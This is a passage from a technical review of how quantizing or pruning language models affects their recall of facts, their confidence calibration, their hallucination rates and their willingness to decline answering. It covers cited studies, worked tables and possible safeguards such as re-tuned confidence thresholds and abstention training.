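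The figures in the table don't establish overconfidence, although Wu and colleagues use that term. A corrected confidence of 0.5 means that about half of the model's answers with the same raw confidence were right. Even a perfectly calibrated model would be wrong on half of such questions, and the lost facts include only questions the model got wrong, so any confidence above zero would look excessive.

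It is more useful to compare the model's confidence on lost facts with its confidence on questions it still gets right and questions it never could answer. Wu and colleagues report confidence only on lost facts, but their method allows a rough comparison with the model's other errors. Isotonic regression makes average confidence equal to accuracy on the questions used to fit it. Llama answered 26% of the PopQA questions correctly before compression, so if its accuracy at 4 bits was similar or lower, its average confidence over all answers was about a quarter or less. Right answers tend to have higher confidence, so the average for wrong answers must have been lower still.

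The 4-bit model's confidence in a wrong answer about a newly lost fact was typically 0.50 to 0.60, at least twice its average for wrong answers. A confidence threshold that blocked most of the model's ordinary errors would still let through many of its errors about newly lost facts.

It is unknown how a compressed model's confidence on lost facts compares with its confidence on answers that stayed right. The near-tie account suggests that confidence should be somewhat lower on the lost facts, because compression is most likely to overturn answers that had only a narrow lead. Wu and colleagues could check this by plotting the confidence of the two groups together. If the distributions overlapped almost completely, no threshold could separate the lost facts from the retained ones.

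Compressed models aren't consistently more confident in their errors about popular subjects. Their median confidence on lost facts was higher for the most popular subjects than for the least popular in 78 of 105 models on Head-to-Tail, but in only 55 of 105 on PopQA.

### Why calibration can improve as a model collapses

When Wu and colleagues quantized Llama more heavily with GPTQ, its confidence on lost facts fell. At 4 bits, the model lost 22% of its correct PopQA answers, and its median confidence on the lost answers about the least popular subjects was 0.50. These figures were 53% and 0.38 at 3 bits, and 97% and 0.03 at 2 bits.

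The last figure doesn't show whether the 2-bit model's raw probabilities were high or low. Only 1% of its answers were right, so the correction had to assign nearly all of them a confidence close to zero.

For the same reason, expected calibration error can fall as a model stops working. When accuracy and corrected confidence are both about 1%, the gap between them is almost zero. On PopQA, 100 of the 105 compressed models had a lower calibration error than their originals, by up to 2.5 percentage points. Wu and colleagues warn that some of the largest reductions came from models that had stopped working.

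Confidence didn't always fall with accuracy. In Qwen3-8B, removing 15% of the layers instead of 10% raised the loss rate from 58% to 61% and the median confidence on lost facts about the least popular subjects from 0.62 to 0.72.

The correction may not have worked properly when Wu and colleagues quantized Llama to 2 bits with OmniQuant. They report that the model's median confidence on lost facts stayed around 0.4, although at most 1.9% of its answers were right. The lost facts made up about a quarter of all the questions, so if half of them had a confidence of at least 0.4, the average confidence over all the questions would be at least 5%. A working correction should have brought that average much closer to the model's accuracy.

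### Raw confidence in other compressed models

*Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs* (2025) reports that quantization changed average confidence only slightly, and that 4-bit models were usually a little less confident than the originals. The larger drops included 13% for LLaMA-2-7B on a toxicity test and 10% for Mistral-7B on HellaSwag.

A compressed model can become more overconfident even when its confidence falls slightly, if its accuracy falls further. *Bits or permutations?* (2026) found that small models answering multiple-choice questions were already overconfident, and that quantization made this worse because confidence in the chosen answer held steady while accuracy dropped. According to *Quantisation Reshapes the Metacognitive Geometry of Language Models* (2026), a 2024 study by Proskurina and colleagues found that 4-bit GPTQ increased calibration error and did the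 most damage where the original model was already uncertain. This would be expected if the first answers to change are those the original model barely preferred to the alternatives.

However, compression does not always increase calibration error. *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026) compared eight models with fewer than 2 billion weights at 16, 8 and 4 bits on five tests. Of the 80 changes in calibration error, 11 stood out from noise when considered individually, compared with about 4 expected by chance, and they had no consistent direction. The two largest increases came from a shift in which reply the model favoured. For example, a model that starts to prefer "yes" can become badly calibrated on yes-or-no questions without losing any facts.

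Abbas and colleagues also show that, in small models, the scoring method can determine whether quantization appears to improve or reduce accuracy. They tested SmolLM2-1.7B on 2,000 questions from HaluEval, where the model must choose between a correct answer and an invented one. Quantizing the model to 4 bits raised accuracy by 9.8 points when they compared the two answers' average log-probability per token, but lowered it by 13.6 points when the model had to choose a letter.

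Calibration can also change while accuracy stays level. In *Don't Go Breaking My LLM*, Tropeano, Maistro and colleagues (2026) removed up to 16 attention layers from five models and tested them on eight datasets, including school science questions and sentiment analysis. Removing eight layers reduced accuracy by less than six points in nearly every case. But calibration error tended to grow in the Mistral and Llama models as more layers were removed, and it sometimes fluctuated much more than accuracy.

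Tropeano and colleagues suggest that small changes in the logits can alter a model's confidence without changing its answer. Developers therefore can't assume from stable accuracy that an old confidence threshold still works. In the Qwen models, calibration improved on sentiment analysis, possibly because confidence and accuracy fell together. The tests were all classification or multiple choice, so they don't show how removing attention layers affects confidence in recalled facts.

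### Guessing and declining

Confidence matters less if the model declines to answer when it has lost a fact. A hallucination rate can measure this. In the sense used here, it is the share of the questions not answered correctly on which the model guesses instead of declining:

hallucination rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + declined questions)

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and compression then changes some of its answers. The table shows several possible outcomes.

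| | Right | Wrong | Declined | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before compression | 400 | 300 | 300 | 50% |
| 60 facts lost, all now guesses | 340 | 360 | 300 | 54.5% |
| 60 facts lost, half now guesses | 340 | 330 | 330 | 50% |
| 60 facts lost, all now declined | 340 | 300 | 360 | 45.5% |
| No facts lost, 60 declined questions now guesses | 400 | 360 | 240 | 60% |

In the three middle rows, the compressed model has lost the same 60 facts, but its hallucination rate may go up, stay the same or go down. It goes up only if the model guesses on the lost facts more often than it already guessed on the other questions it couldn't answer. In the last row, the model hasn't lost any facts, yet its hallucination rate rises the most. A developer therefore can't use the hallucination rate alone to work out how much knowledge compression has removed, or knowledge loss alone to predict how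 many new falsehoods to expect.

Changes in a model's willingness to answer can affect its hallucination rate more than changes in its knowledge do. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) tested uncompressed models with different amounts of reasoning before they answered. When gpt-oss-20b reasoned for longer on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, 95% of its new hallucinations were on questions it had previously declined. Grok-3 mini hallucinated less with more reasoning, and 93% of the reduction came from declining to answer rather than answering correctly. Compression might change willingness to answer in a similar way, but that would need to be tested separately.

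Very few studies test whether a quantized model admits that it doesn't know an answer it used to know. Studies of lost facts usually count declined questions as wrong, so they can't show how often this happens. Wu and colleagues' confidence results have the same problem, because their scoring looks for the correct answer anywhere in the response and counts "I'm not sure" as a lost fact. The model may give a stock phrase like that a high probability, so some of the confident errors could be refusals. Counting them would require only another pass through the saved responses.

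The closest evidence comes from a test of social bias. In *Effects of Model Scale and Quantization on Social Bias and Abstention*, Paxton, Wuraola and Thakker (2026) compared 50 quantized versions of models with their full-precision originals. They gave the models short passages about two people and asked which person fitted a description. "Unknown" was the right answer only when the passage didn't say.

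Quantization had no consistent effect on how often the models chose "Unknown". The largest change was in an 8-bit version of SmolLM2-1.7B, which also rounded activations. Its rate of unnecessary "Unknown" answers rose by 16 percentage points and its rate of appropriate ones by 11, while overall accuracy fell only from 43.3% to 42.9%. A 4-bit version of Qwen3-1.7B became less likely to choose "Unknown" when the passage contained the answer. The rate of unnecessary "Unknown" answers changed in the same direction with all five wordings of the prompt in only 13 of the 50 versions.

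This test requires the model to detect whether a passage contains the answer. Detecting that a fact is missing from its own weights may be a different ability, so the results of Paxton and colleagues show only that quantization can make a model decline to answer more or less often.

Studies of refusal are more common, but they mostly concern harmful requests, and a model can become more likely to refuse those while still guessing at facts it doesn't know, such as the birthplace of a minor author. The studies also disagree on whether compression makes models refuse more or less. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (2026) found one clear increase in refusal and one clear decrease among three small 4-bit models.

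A response that looks like an admission of ignorance can be false. In one run by Singh and colleagues, the 2.6-bit version of IBM's Granite-4.0-H-1B responded that "dirge" wasn't an English word and might be a misspelling of "dire". In another run, it wrote a sentence in which a doctor prescribed a dirge to a patient. A scoring program that looks for phrases such as "not recognized" might count the first response as declining to answer, even though it contains a false claim about English.

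### Setting a new threshold after compression

The simplest safeguard is to withhold answers when the model's confidence is below a threshold. A threshold chosen for the full-precision model may not suit the compressed one, so the developer should choose it again by testing the compressed model on labelled questions.

*Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) used a multiple-choice science exam to test a method for deciding which answers are safe enough to give. The method is calibrated on labelled questions and aims to keep the error rate below 10%. Quantizing to 4 bits lowered the accuracy of three models by 2.8 to 3.7 points. When the researchers repeated the calibration on the quantized models, the error rate stayed below the limit for all three, but the 4-bit version of Gemma answered fewer questions.

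Such a limit applies to errors on average, on questions like those used to set it, so it doesn't guarantee that the model will decline to answer a question about any particular lost fact. The corrected confidences of Wu and colleagues suggest that lost facts would be over-represented among the remaining errors.

### Disagreement between two quantized copies

Many people who run models on their own computers could keep the same model at two levels of precision. Khan and T (2026), in *One Model, Two Precisions*, tested whether disagreement between the two copies is a useful warning. They ran an 8-bit copy of a small Qwen3 model and a lower-bit copy on the same 8,398 multiple-choice questions. They treated the 8-bit copy's answer as more doubtful when the lower-bit copy assigned it a lower probability.

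They compared this signal with entropy, which measures how evenly the 8-bit model spreads its probability over the options and needs no second copy of the model. They also tried rerunning the 8-bit model with the options in a different order. The table shows how well each signal identified wrong answers on half of the questions. A score of 1 means every wrong answer looked more doubtful than every right one, and 0.5 is no better than chance. The extra work is how much weight data the computer has to read, compared with one run of the 8-bit model.

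| Warning signal | Extra work | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-1.7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy of the 8-bit model's answer | 0 | 0.682 | 0.767 |
| Doubt of a 6-bit copy | 0.76 | 0.684 | 0.766 |
| Doubt after reordering the options | 1.00 | 0.732 | 0.809 |

The second copy was no better than entropy. The near-tie account could explain this, because disturbing the weights mostly changes answers with narrow margins, and the 8-bit model's own probabilities already show that those margins are narrow. In the smaller model, the two signals were closely related, with a rank correlation of 0.83. Adding random noise to the weights worked about as well as rounding them, so there was no sign that quantization made the second copy especially useful.

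A more heavily compressed copy gave a worse signal. With a 3-bit copy of the smaller model, the 8-bit answer was slightly more likely to be right when overall disagreement was greater (a score of 0.41). The 3-bit copy answered almost at random, so its probabilities differed most from the original's when the original was confident.

Reordering the options worked better, and *Bits or permutations?* also found that disagreement among reordered runs was a better guide to whether an answer was right than the confidence from a single run. Qwen3-0.6B answered 49.6% of the questions correctly. When Khan and T kept only the half of its answers that seemed most certain, accuracy rose to 62.3% with entropy, 63.0% with the second copy and 66.2% with reordering, so even with the best method about a third of the kept answers were wrong. Questions that require a written answer have no options to reorder.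 Rewording them might have a similar effect, but this experiment didn't test that.

Khan and T looked for errors of every kind, and most errors in such small models probably involve facts the models never learned. A second copy at a higher precision of 8 bits should be much better at identifying facts lost in compression, because 8-bit models keep nearly all of the original's knowledge. But anyone who can run the 8-bit copy on every question could use its answers instead.

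### Training a model to notice what is missing

A developer could also train a compressed model to decline to answer when it has lost the information it needs. *Compression-Aware Abstention* (Khodabandehlou and Krishnamachari, 2026) did this for information lost from the prompt instead of from the weights. While a model runs, it stores numbers for every token in its prompt, and some methods save memory by deleting the numbers for tokens that seem unimportant. If the answer was in those tokens, the model may make one up.

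In one example, the model was asked who founded the company that distributed the film *UHF*. The answer in the full text was Mike Medavoy. The compression method removed his name but left the rest of the text fluent, and the model answered "Kevin Smith".

Khodabandehlou and Krishnamachari knew which tokens each method would delete, so they could label about 2,600 training examples automatically. The model had to give the answer if the answer's tokens had survived and decline if they hadn't. The researchers trained a small LoRA adapter for Qwen2.5-7B and tested it on 463 new examples, of which 366 no longer contained the necessary evidence. Confident wrong answers on these 366 fell from 232 to 7.

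The total overstates how well the method works, because most of the examples that the model should decline had most of their text deleted. A simple rule based only on the amount of deleted text would have made the right choice more often than the trained model. The 48 examples with half of their text deleted are a better test, because they include nearly equal numbers that the model should answer and should decline. A version trained on several deletion methods responded correctly to 69% of these, compared with 54% for an untrained model instructed to decline when the evidence was insufficient. With so few examples, that difference could be due to chance.

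When only a fifth of the text was missing, the instruction made the untrained model decline 49% of the questions it could still have answered, compared with 3–10% for the trained versions. Telling a quantized model to say "I don't know" when unsure might also stop it from answering questions about facts it had kept, along with those it had lost.

These results came from removing tokens from the prompts. When Khodabandehlou and Krishnamachari compressed the stored numbers directly, as a real system would, the untrained model answered only 4% of the questions whose evidence had survived. Training raised this to 25%.

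A developer could adapt the method to lost facts by asking the full-precision and quantized models the same questions. The developer would then train the quantized model to decline the questions that only the full-precision model answered correctly, and to answer those that both answered correctly. This training would be useful only if the quantized model also learned to decline questions about lost facts that weren't among the examples, which requires its activations to differ between lost and kept facts. They might differ if a wrong answer has become only slightly more probable than the right one, but the top answers can also be close in probability on questions that the model still answers correctly.
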